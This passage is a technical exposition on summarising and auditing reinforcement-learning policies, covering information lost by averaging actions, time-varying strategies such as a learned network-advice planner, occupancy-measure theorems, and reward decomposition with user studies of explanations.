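The table grows quickly because each added condition multiplies the number of rows by the number of values it can take. For the four kinds of support that Buçinca and colleagues studied, keeping the user's need for cognition and whether the AI is right gives four rows. Adding the consideration that decides the question gives 16, and keeping everything gives 64. A condition with many values also has an unfair advantage in step 3. In the science tutor, "which question the student got wrong" recovers the entire loss, but a table with a row for every question is no longer a summary. It therefore makes sense to compare candidates that add similar numbers of rows.

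Picking one condition at a time can also miss conditions that matter only in combination. Timme and Lapish give an example in which an outcome depends on whether two variables match. A tutor would behave this way if it gave hints to stuck students in the first half of the session and to close students in the second. Each condition alone recovers nothing, because the share of hints is 50% whichever value the condition takes, but the two together recover a full bit. If the total from step 1 is large and no single condition recovers much of it, the next step is to try pairs.

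The policy's own recent actions are also candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) point out that measures of simplicity usually judge each action separately and so overlook repetition. In one of their mazes, the shortest path alternates strictly between up and right. The action shares are 50/50, but each move can be predicted exactly from the one before it.

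### Lost information and harm

Bits measure how unpredictable the policy becomes to someone who has only the summary, not what happens if that person relies on it. Suppose a fitness adviser tells users to stop and see a doctor whenever they report chest pain, which happens on 1% of visits, and otherwise tells them to carry on. The average policy, "99% carry on, 1% see a doctor", loses only 0.08 bits, even though it omits that the 1% are the users with chest pain. Another adviser alternates between two equally good stretches depending on whether the date is odd or even. Its average loses a full bit, although not knowing the rule harms nobody.

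Tutor A shows the same mismatch inside a single policy. In a class where half the wrong answers come from stuck students, its average policy is a coin toss, with a divergence of exactly 1 bit in each state. The expected reward lost by replacing a choice with a coin toss is the state's criticality, defined in the previous section, which is nearly six times as high for a stuck student as for a close one. The two states contribute equally to the information lost, but most of the lost reward comes from the stuck students. The general formula for the cost is

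$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \bar{\pi}(a)\big]\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which is 0.126 for this class. Always giving a hint would cost only 0.0375, so the average is the closest description of Tutor A without being the best simple replacement for it. Where choices affect later states, the formula covers replacing one choice and then returning to the original policy. Running a summary for a whole session can cost more, and needs a separate test.

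Navigation experiments by Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, show where following a policy's average behaviour can lose reward. In one task, a simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step loses 1 point and stepping into the cliff loses 100. During training, they penalised the walker whenever its action probabilities in a square departed from its overall action shares. As they raised the penalty, the policy became close to its average over much of the grid but kept distinct behaviour on the narrow safe path above the cliff. In the other task, on a frozen lake, the exceptions were near the holes and the goal.

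The form of the best policy under such a penalty explains this pattern. Leibfried and Grau-Moya show that, for a given average, it is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \bar{\pi}(a)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where λ is the price of using information about the state. (*Q* here includes the penalties on later steps.) If the actions' Q-values are close together compared with λ, the exponential barely changes anything and the policy follows its average. If they are far apart, the better action dominates. Designers who want a policy that is easy to summarise could train it this way, though at a cost: in both of Wu and Sims's tasks, policies that used less information earned less. When the researchers kept switching to new maps, a stronger penalty softened the immediate drop in performance but also lowered the level the policy eventually reached. There is a catch for the summary as well. Training of this kind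 removes mainly the information that wasn't worth much, so a small remaining loss may consist almost entirely of the exceptions that matter.

More information about the state in a policy's actions doesn't mean better results across different tasks, either. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, each picture had its own correct key. In another, one key was correct for every picture, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. People's choices depended less on the picture in the second task, and they earned more.

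A report on a summary should therefore give more than the total divergence, because the divergence in each state shows where the average is most misleading. For the fitness adviser, the divergence is 6.6 bits when a user reports chest pain and 0.01 bits otherwise, but the weighted total is only 0.08 bits. Listing the few states with the largest divergences alongside those with the largest gaps between Q-values would reveal an exception like this one, which the procedure for choosing conditions might drop because it recovers so little.

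### Weights and small samples

The loss, like the action shares, depends on how the states are weighted. Tutor A's average loses 1 bit when stuck and close students are equally common, 0.47 bits in the strong class and 0.72 bits in the weaker one. The loss is smaller in the strong class because a reader who expects silence is usually right, though the tutor's actions depend on the state just as much in every case.

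Many training methods discount later steps, weighting a visit at step *t* by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that the result about averages holds for these weights too. With γ = 0.9, the first choice of a session counts about nine times as much as the 22nd, so a summary computed this way mostly describes how sessions begin. A student or teacher probably won't read it that way.

Anyone who can query the policy directly can look up its action probabilities and needs data only for the state weights. An outside auditor may have nothing but a log of past decisions, and then the estimated loss tends to be too high. Chance alone makes the action shares differ a little between states, and since mutual information can't be negative, these accidents don't cancel out. Timme and Lapish simulated both policies from the opening example and found that estimates from few observations varied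 widely and leaned upwards, even for the coin-tosser, whose true value is zero. A standard approximation for the excess, which *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* applies to people's judgements, is

$$\frac{(|S|-1)(|A|-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

for |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and *N* logged decisions. With 64 states, four actions and 1,000 decisions, it comes to 0.14 bits, so a policy that ignores the state completely would still appear to use it. Timme and Lapish report an informal rule of more than ten observations for each combination of state and action, which here means over 2,560 decisions.

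The same bias can distort the choice of conditions. If those 1,000 decisions came from 142 users, the user's identity would appear to recover about 0.3 bits even if the policy treated everyone alike. Subtracting the expected excess helps, and so does a randomization test like the one Buçinca and colleagues ran, but with the logged actions shuffled among the states. If a dependence is real, its measured value should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled values. Because the procedure picks the best of several candidates, its result should be compared with the best of the same candidates in each shuffle.

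All these estimates from logs assume that the policy behaves the same way throughout the period. If a tutor gave a hint after every wrong answer in the first half of term and none in the second, the pooled log would show hints half the time, whether students were stuck or close to the answer. The tutor would seem to give hints at random unless the date was one of the candidate conditions.

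## Strategies that change as an interaction proceeds

Real policies can also change partway through an interaction, like the invented tutor that gave hints only in the first half of term. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a "social planner", a policy trained to advise a group of people on who should be connected to whom, and details how its advice changed from round to round.

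### A planner that recommends links

The planner works in a game with 16 players, each linked to some of the others. In every round, a player either cooperates, which costs 0.05 for each linked neighbour and gives each of those neighbours 0.10, or defects, which costs and gives nothing. The group earns most when everyone cooperates, but each player saves money by defecting. After each round, the planner receives the network and the players' latest choices, and recommends links to make or break. The players can accept or reject each recommendation. A game lasts 15 rounds, though the players don't know this. (Below, a "cooperator" is someone who cooperated in the latest round and a "defector" is someone who didn't, so the same person can be both in the course of a game.)

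The researchers trained the planner on up to 50 million rounds with simulated players, whose behaviour they had fitted to data from real people. They then tested it on 208 people in 13 groups, playing for money, and compared it with three simpler planners. One left the network unchanged, one recommended random changes, and one, "cooperative clustering", recommended separating defectors from cooperators and linking cooperators to each other. Across the four conditions, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%.

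| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the learned planner raised cooperation over the course of the game. To find out how, McKee and colleagues counted its recommendations for each type of pair. Sixteen players form 120 pairs, so 13 groups playing 15 rounds gave it 23,400 chances to recommend a change:

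| Pair | Chances to add a link | Recommended adding | Chances to remove a link | Recommended removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1,854 | 99% | 12,324 | 3% |
| Cooperator and defector | 2,631 | 58% | 5,268 | 50% |
| Two defectors | 809 | 0% | 514 | 100% |

A state-independent summary of these counts is that the planner recommends adding about 63% of missing links and removing about 19% of existing ones. The table is much more informative, because knowing a pair's choices reduces the uncertainty about the planner's advice on existing links from 0.71 bits to 0.42. About two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from the mixed pairs, for which the advice looks close to evenly split.

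Most of the rates are too close to 0% or 100% to change much, but the intermediate rates for mixed pairs average over a clear trend. Early in the game, the planner recommended many new links between cooperators and defectors and seldom recommended breaking existing ones. Later it recommended fewer new links and more removals. McKee and colleagues describe this as a shift from conciliating defectors to protecting cooperators. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations to connect with cooperators in each of the first four rounds, and 0.9 in each of the last four.

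Even late in the game, the planner left defectors connected to the network. They tended to end up at its edge with a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators, and their average earnings never fell below those of cooperators. The planner didn't work by punishing defectors, though someone who read only that it "removes half of the links between cooperators and defectors" might reasonably guess that it did.

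### Testing a summary that keeps the round number

McKee and colleagues then turned their analysis into a second planner, the "encouragement" planner. It uses a table instead of a neural network to look up the probability of each recommendation from the two players' latest choices and the round number. For an existing link between a cooperator and a defector, it recommends removal with a probability of 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in round 15. In the terms used earlier, this planner is a conditional summary that keeps two conditions and itself runs as a policy.

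The information lost by averaging those two rounds follows from the entropy formula in the previous section. Their average is 38.5%, so the loss is

$$H(0.385) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.048) + H(0.722)\big] = 0.962 - 0.565 \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a choice that goes one way with probability *p*. Comparing only the first and last rounds makes the loss look as large as possible. If the probability rose by the same amount every round, averaging over all 15 rounds would lose about 0.14 bits.

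In 14 new groups with 224 human participants, cooperation rose over the game under the encouragement planner, which clearly outperformed all three simpler planners. Like the learned planner, it produced a network with a well-connected core of cooperators.

Groups advised by the learned planner ended up with many links, but tests of two more planners suggest that having many links is not enough to sustain cooperation. A "neutral" planner reproduced the way the number of links developed under the learned planner but ignored players' choices (192 people in 12 groups). Another planner made the network as dense as it could (208 people in 13 groups). Cooperation fell under both, and faster under the second.

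These experiments show that the advice has to take players' choices into account. They don't show that it has to change over time, because no condition kept the learned planner's rates for each type of pair while ignoring the round number. Such a planner would recommend adding 58% of missing links between cooperators and defectors and removing 50% of existing ones in every round. The clustering planner also uses choices and ignores the round, but it follows a different rule, so its weaker results don't settle the question. A planner with fixed rates might do as well as the encouragement planner, or it might alienate defectors early by breaking too many links. Testing it with the simulated players would be an easy first step.

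The encouragement planner may not be exactly as good as the learned one. McKee and colleagues found no significant difference between them (z = −0.3), but their study could have missed one. In their statistical model, cooperation rose with a slope of 0.04 under both planners, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.01 to 0.07 for the learned planner and 0.00 to 0.06 for the encouragement planner. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that the true slopes could differ by about 0.04 in either direction, which is as large as the slopes themselves. To show that the planners are equivalent, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The encouragement planner's slope was still much closer to the learned planner's than to the slope under cooperative clustering, which was −0.07.

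### When the order of choices is everything

How much the learned planner would lose without its trend is unknown, but an invented example shows how large such a loss can be. An investor starts with one unit of money and has five rounds. In each round, the investor can leave all the money invested, and it grows by 40%, or spend it all, which ends the game. Money unspent after the fifth round is worth nothing.

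The best plan is to invest four times and then spend, which yields 1.4⁴, or 3.84 units. Its action shares are 80% "invest" and 20% "spend". Now suppose someone takes those shares as instructions and chooses at random each round, investing with probability 0.8 and spending with probability 0.2:

| What happens | Probability | Amount spent | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends in round 1 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
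| Spends in round 2 | 0.160 | 1.40 | 0.224 |
| Spends in round 3 | 0.128 | 1.96 | 0.251 |
| Spends in round 4 | 0.102 | 2.74 | 0.281 |
| Spends in round 5 | 0.082 | 3.84 | 0.315 |
| Never spends | 0.328 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.27 |

The random investor gets 1.27 units on average, a third of what the original plan yields. Part of the loss comes from games in which the investor never spends the money. But even if the rules require the investor to spend any remaining money in round 5, the average only rises to 2.53.

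Under the original rules, the best strategy that ignores the round spends with a probability of about 36% each round. It yields 1.46, more than the 80/20 split. Most of the loss therefore comes from ignoring the round rather than from choosing the wrong shares. Adding one condition to the summary ("invests until the last round, then spends") recovers the whole loss.

### Four causes of change

A trend in a policy's choices doesn't show what produces it. Suppose a tutor gives hints after 70% of wrong answers in September and after 30% in December. There are at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different summary:

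| Cause | How it could reduce the share of hints | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time is an input | The program receives the number of weeks until the exam and gives fewer hints as the exam approaches | "Gives fewer hints near the exam" |
| The policy has memory | The program keeps count and stops after 20 hints to the same student | "Gives each student at most 20 hints" |
| The states drift | A fixed rule gives hints to stuck students, and fewer students are stuck by December | "Gives hints to stuck students" |
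| The policy is still learning | The program has updated its rule using the autumn's results | "Gave hints 70% of the time in September and 30% in December" |

Tutor A's share of hints would drift like this if the proportion of wrong answers that came from stuck students fell from 70% to 30%. This share differed between the strong class and the weaker one for the same reason.

**Time as an input.** When an interaction has a fixed end, the best action often depends on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car that is stuck in a slow queue and has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue gives the car a 50% chance of moving forward one place. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash.

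When a car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, because it succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, the car can wait first and overtake only if it has to, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking immediately, and trying again if the car hasn't moved, gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, assuming that the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. The best action in the same position therefore depends on how much time is left. In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a policy that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt to it. Policies without that input learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and the mixtures varied with the random starting point of training.

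They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a limited time. Given the remaining time as an input, it hopped forward efficiently and then dived forward at the end. The dive takes up very little of the run, so it would barely affect an average of the robot's behaviour. But the robot falls over, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants it to keep going.

Some policies keep information from earlier steps in an internal memory, such as the values a recurrent neural network carries from one step to the next. These policies can give different advice to two users in the same current situation because of what happened before. Designers can also include parts of the history in the state, such as the count of failed attempts in the volume lesson, so that a policy without internal memory can respond to them.

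**Drifting states.** A fixed policy without a clock or a memory can still produce a strong trend if the situations it meets change, often because of its own actions. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained resource-sharing planner whose generosity depends on how much is in the common pool, which in turn depends on its earlier allocations.

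**Continued learning.** The HeartSteps app described earlier updated its forecasts while people were using it, so a change in its suggestions could reflect a change in either the user or the policy. (A later section covers policies that developers replace with retrained versions.) Continued learning can be hard to separate from drifting states. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned economic and social policies, describes a planner that could reward or penalise players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It first learned to reward cooperation. As cooperation spread, rewards became more expensive, and the planner switched to penalising defection. The planner's rule and the players' behaviour were both changing, so the switch alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

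The cause is easier to identify for the link-recommending planner of McKee and colleagues. Its training ended before it interacted with any of the people in the test, which rules out continued learning. Its neural network was not recurrent, which rules out internal memory. Their article lists the planner's observations as the network of players and the players' latest choices, without mentioning the round number. This suggests that drifting states are the cause, but the planner's architecture also processes features of the players' network as a whole, and the round number could be one of them.

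If the planner didn't receive the round number, it must have been responding to other things that changed during the game. By round 15, most of the cooperators are already connected to each other, so a link between a cooperator and a defector sits in a different network than it would in round 1. The defectors may differ too, since anyone still defecting after 14 rounds of encouragement may be harder to persuade. The network also reflects past behaviour, because a player with few links has probably defected before. The planner could therefore respond to a player's record without remembering it.

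In that case, the round number in the encouragement planner stands in for conditions in the network. This works as long as new groups develop roughly as the original 13 did, which seems to have been true of the 14 groups in the follow-up. In a group that starts with only 30% cooperation, the learned planner would respond to the unusual network, while the encouragement planner would still become strict on schedule. Someone using the summary to predict the learned planner's advice to an unusual group would need to know whether that advice depends on the round number or on the state of the network.

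### Why frequencies can't reveal the cause

A standard theorem shows that even a detailed count of how often a policy took each action in each state can fail to reveal whether the policy depends on history.

Suppose a quiz program has a single state and two actions, asking a question and ending the session. One version asks exactly four questions and then stops. Another chooses at random each time, asking a question with probability 0.8 and stopping with probability 0.2. Both ask an average of four questions per session and stop once, so their action shares are identical. They are quite different for a student, though, because the random version stops before asking anything in 20% of sessions, asks exactly four questions in only 8%, and asks more than ten in about 9%.

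Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, use an example of this form to introduce the general result. For any policy, let μ(*s*,*a*) be the expected number of times it takes action *a* in state *s*, with step *t* weighted by γ<sup>*t*</sup>:

$$\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)\right]$$

The term **1**(…) equals 1 when the policy is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call the full set of these numbers the policy's *occupancy measure*. The theorem says that for every policy that depends on history, there is a *stationary* policy, one that uses only the current state, with exactly the same occupancy measure. To construct it, take each action in each state in the same proportion as the original policy does:

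$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')}$$

The proof rests on an accounting identity. Visits to a state *s′* come either from sessions that begin there or from transitions out of other states. If *p*₀ is the probability of starting in a state and *P* is the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, then

$$\mu(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

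where μ(*s′*) is the total over all actions in *s′*. The original policy satisfies this equation because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the session got there. The stationary policy divides its visits to each state among the actions in the same proportions, so its visits must satisfy the same set of equations. When γ is below 1 and the states are finite in number, the equations have only one solution. The two policies therefore have the same frequencies.

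The stationary policy depends on the discount factor. For the quiz program, the probability of asking another question is 84% with γ = 0.9 and 80% without discounting, as in the example. Laroche and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite sets of states and actions and to cases without discounting, as long as infinite visit totals don't make the proportions undefined. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved the simpler version, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar.

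If the reward depends only on the state and action, equal frequencies also mean equal expected reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this argument to replace a history-dependent policy with a stationary one that has the same expected reward and cost. An overseer who checks only average reward and average cost therefore can't tell the two policies apart. Such an overseer would miss the difference between the quiz programs, which matters if students get tired after six questions.

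The random investor earned much less than the original one because the 80/20 rule ignores the investor's balance and the deadline. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to a description that leaves out the history only if the description keeps everything in the state that affects what happens next and what it is worth. If the state includes the balance, it also reveals the round, since the balance is 1 in round 1, 1.4 in round 2 and so on. The stationary policy with the same frequencies then invests at every balance below 3.84 and spends at 3.84, exactly like the original plan.

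Pooled frequencies can hide continued learning just as completely. Laroche and colleagues consider a log from a policy that updates after every session. They show that picking one of its successive versions at random at the start of each session would produce frequencies that a single stationary policy can also reproduce. A stationary policy could therefore match the totals in a log whose early and late entries come from very different rules.

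The order of events distinguishes these cases. The random version would produce a quiz log with exactly four questions in each of three sessions only about once in 1,800 times. Adding up the actions before looking at the sessions loses this evidence.

### Checking for change over time

The checks below go from least to most demanding, and the later ones are worth doing only if the earlier ones show a change in strategy or do not rule one out.

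1. **Plot the choices by round.** For each action, calculate its share separately in every round, and show how many choices each share is based on. It helps to do this within a few types of case as well as overall. In the network game, a single plot of all removals would mix the mixed pairs, where the advice changes, with a much larger number of links between cooperators, where it hardly can.
2. **Compare early with late.** Choose the rounds before looking at the plot, or the comparison will tend to pick out the most striking accident. Use rates as well as counts. The fall from 1.4 to 0.9 recommendations per defector could have happened simply because fewer links were missing later on, but the plots of McKee and colleagues show that the rate of recommending them fell too. It is also important to compare the same sessions at both times. If stuck students tend to quit early, the late rounds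 contain fewer of them, and the share of hints falls even if nothing changes for the students who stay.
3. **Hold the state fixed and vary the time.** Give the policy the same situation with different round numbers and record what it does. If its choices change, time is an input that matters.

The margin of error for the early–late comparison should treat each group or session as one observation, because the choices within it influence each other. The network experiment had 23,400 chances to recommend a change but only 13 separate groups. Thirteen groups can still be enough to detect a trend, because if a policy had no trend and each group were equally likely to drift either way, all 13 would drift in the same direction only about once in 4,000 experiments.

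The third check extends to the other causes. In each case, the auditor changes one thing and keeps the rest the same:

| Change this | Keep this the same | If the choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Round number | Rest of the state, history, version of the policy | Time is an input |
| Earlier events | Current state, version of the policy | The policy has memory |
| Version of the policy | Current state, history | The policy has learned |

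If none of these changes affects the policy's choices but the plot still shows a trend, the cause is drifting states. The auditor can confirm this by reweighting the late rounds to match the early rounds' mix of states, which should make the trend disappear. If the policy is partly random, the auditor should again compare action probabilities.

Pardo and colleagues published a check of this kind for the car in the queue. Their chart has a column for each position and a row for each amount of remaining time, and the shade shows the probability of overtaking. Each column shows how the policy's choice changes with the remaining time at a fixed position.

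The check is harder when time and state are closely linked. A round-1 network as dense as a typical round-12 network may never occur, so the check may again rely on impossible states. One solution is to compare only rounds that share similar states. Another is to start simulated games from a late-game network and see whether the policy behaves as it does late or early in ordinary games. An auditor with only a log can't run either experiment and has to search it for matching states from early and late rounds, which may leave few cases to compare.

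### Summaries that show time

Once an auditor has found a trend, the summary should show it. The simplest way is to report the share of each action in each round, or in a few stages such as "first four rounds" and "last four rounds". Some recent methods also show what the policy is likely to do after a given decision.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, start from the observation that a Q-value hides time just as an action share does. As a single total, it doesn't show when any of the rewards will arrive. Their method splits it into one expected outcome per step:

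$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here *O*<sub>*h*</sub> is the expected reward *h* steps after the action. The same method works for events, in which case *O*<sub>*h*</sub> is the probability that the event happens at that step. In practice, the explanation covers a limited number of steps.

They demonstrate it with a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them before running out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks a tenth of the moves. If the taxi starts with ten units, it will most likely collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 9 or 10. If it starts with nine, it will most likely refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and collect the passenger from about step 18 onwards. An overall count of the taxi's actions would not show that one unit of fuel changes their order.

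The method explains only one action in one state, but it could contribute to a summary of the whole policy, because averaging the curves over typical starting states gives the share of each event at each step. Its predictions are accurate on average, with typical errors below about 2.5 percentage points, but some are much worse. The largest error for actions the policy chose was between 12 and 28 percentage points, depending on the event, and for some actions it didn't choose, the error reached 78 points. Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, so it isn't yet known whether the curves help people understand a policy.

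*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) builds the forecast into the policy. The policy is a human-readable decision tree that outputs its current action along with predictions of its next few. An earlier variant held the policy more closely to its predicted actions, which can hurt performance when events are unpredictable. The main version lets the policy depart from its predictions and trains them to match the actions it later takes, so users get a short-term plan that may need revising.

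A policy's choices can also change in response to forecasts among its inputs. A video-streaming program, for instance, may lower the picture quality while the connection is still fast because the connection is forecast to slow down. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, developed a tool that distinguishes such anticipation from a reaction to current conditions. It converts each input into a short description, such as "throughput has risen to a high level but will probably drop", and keeps statistics on which actions follow each description. From these it calculates how much the current value and the forecast each influenced a decision. This takes under a millisecond per decision, so an operator can follow the two influences through an entire session. The tool also uses mutual information to rank the inputs over the whole policy. Its explanations exposed problems in how a streaming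 program used its forecasts, and a redesigned version achieved a 9% higher average bitrate.

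## Summarising the policy's goals instead of its actions

A fixed goal can produce a strategy that changes over time. The investor in the previous section had a single goal, to spend as much as possible before the game ended. That description mentions neither the round nor the balance, but anyone who knows the rules can work out all five choices from it, which they couldn't do from the action shares. Goals can also explain choices that look inconsistent across states. Tutor A gives hints to stuck students and stays silent with those close to a solution, and the description "puts nine-tenths of the weight on today's problem" explains both choices.

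However, to predict a policy's choice from its goal, the reader has to know what each action does. A teacher who knows Tutor A's weights but believes that hints help every student today would predict that Tutor A gives everyone hints.

### Splitting the reward into components

If the designers' reward formula is available, *reward decomposition* can connect it to the policy's choices. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted the idea from research on faster learning. Explaining one choice takes three steps, and a fourth produces a global summary:

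1. Write the reward as a sum of components whose names mean something to the reader. The tutor's reward has two, today's problem and next week's. A simulated moon lander has more, including a crash penalty, a landing bonus and fuel costs. If the formula exists only as code, a language model can separate the parts, as it does in the system that *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes.
2. Learn a Q-value for each component. These add up to the ordinary Q-value.
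3. In a given state, subtract the rejected action's components from those of the chosen action. Positive differences are reasons for the choice, and negative ones are reasons against it.
4. Average the differences over states, and report the state weighting.

For component *c*, chosen action *a* and rejected action *b*, steps 2 and 3 are

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c(s)=Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_c(s,b)$$

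When Tutor A gives a stuck student a hint, the component for today's problem is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, compared with 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 for silence. The component for next week's problem is 0.03 for the hint and 0.05 for silence. The differences are +0.45 and −0.02, so the hint has the higher total only because of today's problem.

Step 2 is harder when choices affect later states, because a component's Q-value depends on what the policy does next. All the components have to assume the same future actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore find the action with the highest total in the next state and update every component as if the policy will take it:

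$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big(r_c+\gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})\big), \qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The components provably converge to the correct values when a table stores them, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. An older method, HRA, computes each component as if the policy will pursue that component alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once. The gold component included the reward for collecting gold bars later, and the treasure component included the reward for coming back for the treasure, so waiting appeared to earn both.

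When a reward has many components, even one comparison can be long. The "minimal sufficient explanation" of Juozapaitis and colleagues keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. Suppose a hint scores +5 for today's problem, +3 for keeping the student in the session and +1 for saving time, but −5.5 for next week's problem and −0.5 for cluttering the screen. The disadvantages total 6, which the two largest advantages outweigh together but not alone. The 5.5 lost on next week's problem is larger than either advantage, which is enough to show that both are needed, so the explanation includes only three of the five components.

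Splitting a Q-value into reward components doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) therefore splits the Q-value by time, like the method of Ruggeri and colleagues in the previous section. *TalkToAgent* offers both kinds of split.

### Averaging the components

The table gives the differences for Tutors A and B and for the tutor with equal weights, assuming that stuck and close students are equally common:

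| Tutor | Student and choice | Today's problem | Next week's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (*w* = 0.9) | Stuck: hint | +0.45 | −0.02 |
| | Close: silence | +0.09 | −0.015 |
| | Average | +0.27 | −0.018 |
| B (*w* = 0.1) | Stuck: silence | −0.05 | +0.18 |
| | Close: hint | −0.01 | +0.135 |
| | Average | −0.03 | +0.158 |
| Equal weights (*w* = 0.5) | Stuck: hint | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| | Close: hint | −0.05 | +0.075 |
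| | Average | +0.10 | −0.013 |

Tutors A and B have identical action shares, but their averages have opposite signs. A's choices increase success today but reduce it next week, and B's do the reverse. A reader who saw only these two averages would understand how the tutors differ.

The third average misleadingly makes the tutor appear to favour today's problem, although its weights are equal, because a hint makes such a large difference to a stuck student today. With close students, the same tutor gives up some success today for more next week. In the strong class, where only 10% of wrong answers come from stuck students, the averages become −0.02 for today's problem and +0.058 for next week's. The tutor now seems to favour next week, although neither its weights nor its choices have changed.

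Average differences therefore describe what a policy's choices gain in a particular mix of states, while the weights are the same in every mix. It makes sense to report both, along with how often each component was a reason for the choice.

Averaging the component Q-values themselves, instead of the differences between actions, can also make a component look important when it never affects a choice. Suppose the designers add a reward of 1 for every wrong answer the tutor responds to, whether with a hint or with silence. That component would have the tallest bar in every chart, whereas averaging the differences would correctly give it a value of zero.

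### Testing whether people can identify priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities from its reward components. Some of their agents drove on a simulated highway and earned different rewards for three kinds of behaviour:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
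|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The others played Pacman. One favoured normal pills, one power pills, and one the ghosts that Pacman can eat after taking a power pill. A normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and an edible ghost at least 20. The agent trained on exactly these values still concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who knew only the point values would probably have guessed the opposite order of preference.

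The experiment varied whether participants saw bars showing the component Q-values, and whether the states came from HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action matters most, or from a random sample of the agent's play. Participants without bars watched short clips, while those with bars saw still images. They saw eight states for each highway agent or five for each Pacman agent. They then compared the rewards in pairs, saying which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

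The bars improved accuracy in both environments, with p-values between .014 and .018 on the highway and below .001 in Pacman. Clips of important states beat clips of random states only in Pacman (p = .002). Using important states with the bars made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For Fast and Furious, these were the success rates:

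| | Important states | Random states |
|---|---|---|
| With bars | 55% | 44% |
| Clips without bars | 26% | 18% |

For the ghost-eating Pacman, whose Q-values for ghosts and normal pills were similar, 31% of people who saw bars for important states identified ghosts as more important, compared with 20% of those who saw bars for random states. The evidence for this extra benefit from showing important states is weak, though. For Fast and Furious, the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups with bars were 41–69% and 34–54%, which overlap considerably.

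Participants formed an overall ranking themselves from a handful of states and never saw averaged components, so the study doesn't test the kind of global summary in the tutor table. Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA, the method that can produce inconsistent components. For Pacman, they based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars also displayed. The Pacman result is therefore better evidence that people can read the bars than that the bars reveal an agent's priorities.

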